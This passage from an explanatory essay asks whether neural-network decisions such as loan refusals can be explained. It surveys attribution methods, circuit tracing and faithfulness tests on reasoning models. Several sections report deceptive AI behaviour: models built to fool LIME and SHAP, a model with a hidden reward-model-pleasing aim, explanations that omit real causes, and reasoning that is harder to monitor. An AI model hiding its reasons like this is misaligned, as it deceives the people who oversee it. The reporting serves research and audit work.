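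The network used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edges. This usually produced plain blue sky around an aeroplane, and the network used that blank border as evidence. Its output changed strongly when they changed the padding. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. Another network they studied played a pinball video game better than people do, by nudging the table instead of using the flippers.

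These models are old, but newer ones can have the same problem. A lender's records could contain something like the copyright tag, and a network that relied on it would pass every test that used the same records.

### The same answers by different methods

Specialists can disagree about how a network produces its answers even when they know what the answers are. For example, they have disagreed about how networks do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The main experiments use the equivalent of a 59-hour clock.

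In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, solved the problem. The network represented each number as a point on a circle, added the two angles and read the answer from the total. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that on one circle, the numbers next to the right answer score nearly as well as the answer. The network therefore used several circles that turned at different speeds and combined the results.

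Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and reported that a slightly different network used another, which they named the Pizza. They had fixed the network's attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much it draws on each input. Instead of adding the angles, this network seemed to take the point halfway between the two numbers and work out which slice of the circle it fell in. If the numbers are *x* and *y*, and *c* is a possible answer, the two methods give *c* these scores on one circle:

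Clock: cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*x* − *y*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *c*))

Here *w* sets how fast the circle turns. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to 0 when *x* and *y* are on opposite sides of the circle, because the point halfway between them is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. Zhong and colleagues found that their network's scores were correspondingly weak for such pairs. On each of three circles they isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

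Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this apparent proof that small changes in design could lead networks to different algorithms for the same sums. They examined whole groups of units together in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza network, and it too responded most strongly when the two numbers were close. After comparing hundreds of other networks, they concluded that both designs use the same algorithm.

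*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher-level description of how networks do modular addition. Each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate with the most combined support across the groups. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to programs that follow the same search procedure but store their data differently.

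If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, these networks have one strategy and several mechanisms, which helps a forum that wants only the strategy. But they acknowledge that their analysis covers only modular addition. Specialists also needed about two years to get from the Clock to this description, even though the networks were tiny and everybody already knew the answers to the sums. There are no comparable known answers about whom a bank should lend to.

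### Equally accurate models can disagree about a person

No model predicts every default, and two models that make the same number of mistakes may make them about different people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models are each right about 900 of the same 1,000 applicants. They agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same 100 people, but disagree about 200 applicants, or 20%, if they have no errors in common. Real pairs of models can fall anywhere between these extremes. The two horse classifiers were only 1.15 percentage points apart on horses, but the copyright tag had a large effect on one and almost none on the other.

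The bank can't easily explain the network's strategy by describing how it was built, because "We trained it on our loan records to predict default" may be equally true of a model that would have approved the applicant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses lending as an example of what Black and colleagues call a "crisis of justifiability", because the applicant has grounds to ask why the bank used the model that rejected them. It also cites evidence that predictions vary most near the decision threshold and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

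More powerful models may reduce the problem. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found, across several medical tasks, that models with greater capacity gave less conflicting predictions for individual patients because they were more accurate, but that the problem was still pervasive. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if good models give sharply conflicting predictions for a person, they may be unable to make a reliable one, whatever their overall accuracy. A bank could measure this conflict to pick out cases for a human to review.

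Multiplicity also gives the bank a choice. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) points out that developers can choose the fairest of several equally accurate models. A bank that never looked for alternatives would find it harder to say that it had to use its model for the sake of accuracy.

### Short reasons can be hard to compute

A bank with a perfect copy of its network might still be unable to work out a short reason for a refusal. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal whose software rejects any paper that has more than 10 pages and a font size below 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason for the rejection, meaning that no change in the other facts about the paper would alter the decision. The smallest sufficient reason is usually the most informative.

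Finding a set of facts that settles a network's decision by trial and error would take far too long. If a bank has 100 yes-or-no facts about an applicant, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sets of facts to consider. To check whether just one set of ten facts settles the decision, the bank might have to try every combination of the other 90.

If the bank uses a linear model, which adds up points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold, there is a shortcut for finding a sufficient reason for a refusal. The bank ranks the facts by how strongly they counted towards refusal, keeps the top few fixed, and assumes the most favourable values for everything else. If the applicant would still fall short, those few facts are a sufficient reason. The shortcut does not work in general for a network with several layers, because the effect of one fact can depend on the others.

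Barceló and colleagues proved how hard the problems in the table are for linear models, decision trees (which ask a series of yes-or-no questions) and neural networks. "Easy" means that some method solves the problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

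| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Are these facts a sufficient reason for it? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason for it? | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A counterfactual explanation answers the question about the smallest change, so even this modest kind of explanation can be hard to find for a network. Depth can make it harder. Barceló and colleagues proved that, under a further technical assumption, the question is harder for a certain class of networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. Smallest sufficient reasons can also be hard to find for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

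All these results concern the worst case. A particular bank's network may be much easier to analyse, and an applicant may be satisfied with a short reason, even if it is not the shortest. The proofs cover explanations of single decisions, not of a whole strategy, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. Later papers, including *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025), have extended this kind of analysis to other models.

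### The case that networks are open to inspection

Some researchers think it is misleading to call neural networks black boxes. Engineers can rerun a network's decision a thousand times with one artificial neuron switched off, which nobody can do with a loan officer's brain. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They say the success of this research depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

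Researchers can test claims about a network's strategy, which is a good reason to doubt that the strategy is unknowable in principle. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their suspicion about the copyright tag by editing a photograph and running the model again. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could challenge an earlier interpretation because they could download the networks it described.

However, access to a network's inner workings does not guarantee a single explanation of what it does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible part of it. They found 85 parts that could reproduce the behaviour perfectly on their own, and an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each part as a series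 of logical steps. Most of the resulting 45,000-plus explanations were incompatible with one another. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained one network on several tasks, and they caution that large language models may behave differently.

Much of this ambiguity may not matter to a refused applicant, since all these explanations agree about the network's output. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could settle for explanations that predict what a network will do and show how to change it. A regulator might need more, such as whether a lending network infers an applicant's race on the way to a score. One explanation might include that step, while another that is equally consistent with the tests might leave it out.

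## How well can outsiders recover a network's strategy?

A bank that cannot read its network's strategy from the weights can look for which facts about an applicant affected the output, as most post-hoc explanation software does. It can also try to trace the steps inside the network that led from the application to the answer. People already use explanation software in medicine, finance and law, and researchers have had years to find its faults. Tracing is newer, and its best-known results are about language models.

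### Dividing a score among the facts

Feature attribution gives each fact about an applicant a number for how much it contributed to the output. A popular program called LIME runs many altered copies of the application through the network and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. It then presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

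SHAP, its main rival, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players win together. It starts from a reference applicant and switches the facts one at a time to the real applicant's values. It records how far the output moves at each switch, then averages over every possible order of switching. If there are *n* facts, the contribution of fact *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

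The sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, and |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the output when the facts in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose the bank's score is income minus debts. The applicant, with an income of 40 and debts of 20, scores 20, and a reference applicant with an income of 60 and debts of 10 scores 50. Switching the income from 60 to 40 takes 20 off the score, and switching the debts from 10 to 20 takes off another 10. The order of the switches makes no difference, because each fact only adds to or subtracts from the score.

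| Reference applicant | Reference score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, debts 10 | 50 | −20 | −10 | 20 |
| Income 40, debts 10 | 30 | 0 | −10 | 20 |

Income is the main reason for the low score when the comparison is with the richer applicant, but debts are the only reason when it is with somebody on the same income. Both rows correctly describe the same score from the same rule.

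*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three desirable properties: they add up to the output, a missing fact gets 0, and a fact's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much. But the values are unique only after someone has chosen the reference data to average over. SHAP normally uses the training data, and a bank that used only applicants it had approved could get a different main reason for the same decision.

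The answer also depends on whether the bank explains the score or the decision. With a minimum score of 25, the richer reference applicant would still get the loan with an income of 40, or with debts of 20, but not with both. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, whichever of the two changes second causes the whole drop from 1 to 0, and averaging over both orders gives income and debts −½ each. They therefore contributed equally to the refusal, although income contributed twice as much as debts to the score.

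Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of scoring each fact separately. An observer takes a creature for a bee because it has six legs and four wings, and would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A single number for each fact could indicate that the belief depends on the legs, on the wings, or weakly on both, but not that the two work together.

### Methods that disagree

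In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The methods are likely to disagree somewhat because they measure different things. For the score above, LIME would ideally report weights of 1 for income and −1 for debts, which describe how the score responds to small changes. SHAP would report −20 and −10, which describe how the applicant differs from the reference. All but one of the data scientists accepted that such numbers are not comparable but still expected the methods to agree about which facts mattered most.

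Krishna and colleagues tested whether six explanation methods agreed with one another on four datasets: criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of those words appeared in both lists at the same rank. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, who were each described by 20 facts, than about the defendants, who were described by seven. They also tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about simpler models. For the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of a picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

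The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A bank with conflicting explanations could pick the one that suited it best, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for challenging that choice.

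### Heatmaps that outlast the network

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests for heatmaps like those that exposed the copyright tag in the horse photographs.

In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. Maps made by two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even after the network had lost everything it had learned. Maps made by plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed. The results for a fifth method, Integrated Gradients, showed that looking at the maps is not enough to judge them. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the pattern of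 which pixels counted for or against the answer lost its connection to the original almost immediately.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a network. An edge detector's picture of a bird can look like a sensible explanation because it outlines the bird, which is where a person would expect the evidence to be.

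Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image classifier designed to show which patches it relies on, and reported that the maps changed greatly when the weights did. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map can still give a wrong account of what they do.

### Hiding a biased lender

A dishonest bank could go further and build a model that produces misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how. Both programs work by running artificial applications through the model, and these often look unlike real ones. LIME, for example, may add random noise to every fact. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real cases from artificial ones and used it as a switch:

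*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

Here *f* is a model that decides only by race or gender, and *ψ* is a harmless model that uses some other fact as a decoy. Decisions about real people come from *f*, but LIME and SHAP mostly analyze decisions from *ψ*.

The researchers tried this on three sets of records and counted how often the explanation's main reason was no longer race or gender. These are the results with one decoy.

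| Records | Real basis of the decisions | Moved in LIME | Moved in SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

For the German applicants, the decoy was loan payments as a share of income, which would look like a legitimate reason for a refusal.

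The trick has limits. The versions built to fool SHAP matched the openly biased model on only 75% to 91% of new cases, and a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The trick also fails if the detector is poor. A regulator could avoid it by comparing the decisions that real men and women received, since the model has to discriminate in those decisions to serve its purpose. Researchers have also tried to make the explanation programs resist this attack, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

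### When an honest attribution misleads

Even if the bank is honest and the calculation is exact, an applicant may not be able to tell from an input's contribution what they should do. Two models that use only income can illustrate this.

| Income | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the applicant) | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 60 (the reference) | 60 | 60 |

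In both models, income contributes 40 − 60 = −20. An applicant who heard this would look for a better-paid job, but under model 2 a rise in income to 45 or 50 would hurt their chances. No bank would write model 2 by hand, but a network trained on patchy records could learn a dip like this.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, so that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its average for the reference cases, and linear, so that facts with separate effects get separate contributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Suppose someone uses such a contribution to guess which of two behaviours a network has near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income or one that falls. Let *p* be the chance of a correct guess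 for the least favourable network of the first sort, and *q* the same for the second. Then

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The theorem assumes that some reference cases are not too close to the applicant, and that the network could take bent shapes like model 2, which neural networks of reasonable size can. The theorem does not apply if the user knows the model is linear, because contributions then recover the model's behaviour correctly.

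The proof considers the least favourable networks, and SHAP might work better on real ones, so the researchers also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used each method's contributions to predict whether raising a fact's value would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that fact at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of facts, but no method did well on images.

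Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that relied on such a reading. It took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may still be correct, but the theorem shows that a value near zero does not guarantee it.

Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the network repeatedly to find out. Suppose a regulator asks whether changing one fact by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. If *n* random changes are tried, *δ* is the largest change, *ε* is the effect that matters and *L* is the steepest possible response, the chance of detecting the effect is at least

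1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a chance of 92%. If ten facts can change together, the regulator needs roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%, and the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of facts.

### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Repeated runs can show that a decision depends on a fact, but researchers have to look inside the network to find the intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for doing this. A unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers first build a substitute model that is easier to interpret.

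1. They train a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce the output of the model's own units. The training penalises having many features active at once, so each tends to respond to something specific. The researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.
2. They put the features in place of the original units. In a test on a small model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original for half the prompts. When they study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the two match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections.
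3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. The result is an attribution graph, a network of influences leading from the words of the prompt to the next token.
4. They remove the parts with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections may remain, so the researchers group related features by hand.
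5. They return to the original model, suppress or add a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the corrected substitute can give the same answer as the original by a different method. The graph also does not explain attention, so it can show that a figure for debts influenced an answer, but not why the model used that figure rather than another.

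*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method, using 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and a route through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

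This is stronger evidence than a plausible graph. If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them with California features should not have made the network answer with the capital of California.

Another example is closer to the decisions that forums ask about. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, and their strongest input was pregnancy, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

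The researchers also found traces of an aim in a model trained to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, by indulging their supposed quirks. After listing some law schools, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features for the scorers' quirks reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. The same features were active in every conversation in which the model played the assistant. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from other routes, apparently because training had also produced a direct habit of recommending chocolate. Unlike a regulator examining a bank's model, the researchers knew about the hidden aim beforehand.

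### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successful cases as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms occur, and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Even after close study, the researchers remained unsure about some of the model's strategies. In another medical example, the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain. That question is very useful for distinguishing two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared them.

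Interventions can give ambiguous results too. Lindsey and colleagues found features that seemed to make the model decline to answer when it did not recognise a name. Activating the features for unknown names should have stopped the model from naming Michael Jordan's sport, but it did not. Other interventions worked only when the researchers pushed features far beyond their usual activity, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

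Much of the later work tries to make graphs less laborious to read. Anthropic has released tracing tools that outsiders can use on small open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically, but tests this only on two-step factual questions like the one about Dallas, and does not claim to fully identify the mechanism. Researchers then handed more of the work to language models. *ADAG* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise groups of units in open models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, including in cases of harmful medical advice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports useful labels from a simple procedure that ignores how influence flows between features, and suggests searching many graphs for interesting ones.

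Automation could greatly reduce the work of tracing, but it can't recover what the graph left out. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses the graphs more narrowly, to check a model's written reasoning against its internal computation.

### What a court or an applicant could use

A refused applicant could do little with an attribution graph, because it covers only one token of one answer and takes training to read. Running the application again with an income of 45 is a far easier way to find out whether that income would secure the loan. A single graph also doesn't describe a strategy, which would have to cover other applicants. Ameisen and colleagues also examined connections that hold across all prompts. These would come closer to describing a strategy, but they are often harder to read because unrelated features interfere with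 one another.

A court may care more about the actual cause of a decision. Babic and Cohen object that post-hoc explanations are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. They argue that such explanations therefore cannot support judgments such as blame, which depend on the decision-maker's real reasons. The two rows of contributions for the same loan score support the complaint about uniqueness. The complaint about sincerity is weaker against a graph that researchers have checked on the original model, because the check tests what produced the answer. But the check still comes after the fact and covers only part of the cause.

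Interpretability researchers can reply that a partial account may be enough to answer a particular question. Suppose a court wants to know whether a language model that rejected an application inferred the applicant's race from a file that never mentions it. The pre-eclampsia example shows that tracing can find a concept absent from the prompt. If researchers found features for race in the same way, and suppressing them turned the rejection into an approval, the court would have good evidence about that decision even if researchers did not understand the rest of the model.

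Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit, so finding no problem would be only modest evidence that none existed. A bank therefore could not show that its network ignored race just by producing a graph of the network's computations in which race did not appear.

Even the positive finding could be challenged, because a feature can respond to more than one thing. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only the connection with Texas mattered to the answer. A bank's lawyers could argue that a supposed feature for race also responds to a history of frequent moves, and that suppressing it removed a lawful reason for the refusal along with the unlawful one. The researchers would then have to change race and frequent moves separately and see which change reversed the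 refusal.

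## Can a language model explain its own decisions truthfully?

A bank that uses a language model to decide loans can ask it why it refused an applicant, and the model will answer this and follow-up questions. The answers are useful to a forum only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually caused the refusal.

Language models produce two kinds of self-report. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this writing is called a chain of thought. Any language model can also explain a decision on request. The chain of thought is more plausibly part of the decision, because each new word depends on the text before it, whereas an explanation written after the decision cannot have influenced it.

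### The addition example

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its own arithmetic. They asked it to add 36 and 59. In the attribution graph, one group of features estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit had to be 5. Combining these gave the model's answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method instead: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

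The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition from different material. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1, and it learned to produce similar ones. It had to develop its own method for getting sums right, and its training didn't require the explanations to match that method.

The mismatch is harmless here because both methods give 95. But if a lending model based its decisions only on income (strategy B) and generated an explanation that also included debts (strategy A), the explanation would mislead any applicant for whom the two strategies give different decisions.

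### Planting a hint

Tracing is too laborious for checking thousands of explanations. Researchers more often plant a cause themselves and see whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
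4. They check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. A bank could run the same test by adding a note to an application saying the branch manager dislikes the applicant.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased their prompts, for instance by suggesting an answer, and found that the bias changed the models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is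 not necessarily faithful. A model given further training that rewarded exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and another language model judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged relying on the hint. The average acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of hint.

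| Source of the hinted answer | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader supposedly expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

If lending models behave similarly, their reasoning may disclose a blatantly improper influence more often than ordinary deference to somebody's opinion.

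The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also used a method that began with a keyword search, which raised the average to 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any chain of thought that mentioned the professor, while the judge looked for reasoning that depended on the professor's view. A model can mention an influence and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. Similarly, an auditor who searched a bank's records for the word "race" could not tell from the matches alone whether race affected the bank's decisions.

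The same model can score very differently from one test to another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers mentioned the hint. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress mentions of the hint in their answers. Some of the gap may simply be because the prompt asked the models to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Either way, a bank that keeps only the final answers would lose most of this evidence.

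Researchers learn less from planted hints as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint gives them nothing to test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore examined ordinary questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

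### Reasoning that conceals the computation

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful in ways that tests that use hints do not detect. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three kinds of failure and a test for each.

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning acknowledges it |
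| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not describe it | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance drops as expected |
| The model encodes information in its choice or order of words | Reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops |

No leading developer publishes a full set of such tests. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's evaluations still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. The model can do many more tasks without written reasoning, and it is better at controlling what its reasoning contains when told to. That ability weakens the argument that a model could not hide its reasons if it tried, though it does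 not prove that GPT-6 Astra hides anything.

### Whether explanations help people predict decisions

An explanation may leave something out and still tell an applicant what to expect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far explanations help an observer predict a model's decisions in similar cases. The observer sees one case and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to another case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If *p* is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *q* the accuracy with it, the score is

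(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

An observer who improves from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of the 30 percentage points available, a score of 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases drawn mostly from real records, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might resign. Five other language models served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. Explanations of diabetes predictions helped most (43%), and explanations of choices in moral dilemmas helped least (6%).

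Models can answer the same question differently on different runs, which explains some but not all of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, while its explanations scored 35.6%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The first explanation alone would have given a reader no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

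That example, which looks like concealed bias, was not typical. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were no more likely to mislead about a second case if it differed in race, sex or age, but were more likely to if it differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task. However, the models tested had no obvious incentive to mislead, and the researchers leave open what would happen if a model had one.

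### Asking a model for its strategy

An experiment in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to asking a decision-maker for its strategy. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, strategies that nobody had described to them in words, then asked the models to state those strategies. They compared the answers with the models' choices.

They invented 100 shoppers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Any two options differed in five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. For each shopper the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The shopper preferred the option with the higher score:

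score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅

Here each *a* is the value of an attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable, and each *w* is its weight. Suppose Macbeth gives size a weight of 60 and ceiling height a weight of −80, and is choosing between two condos that are equal in every other attribute. A condo with a size of 0.5 and a ceiling height of 0.2 scores 30 − 16 = 14. A condo with a size of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.8 scores 54 − 64 = −10. Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceiling, which people would not predict from common sense.

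The researchers trained each model on 50 choices by each shopper, 5,000 in all. The training data showed the options and the choices but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices for the shoppers, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. These estimates closely matched the original random weights, so the models had learned the strategies.

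The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in separate conversations where the models could not see their choices. They asked ten times for each shopper and averaged the answers. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

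| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
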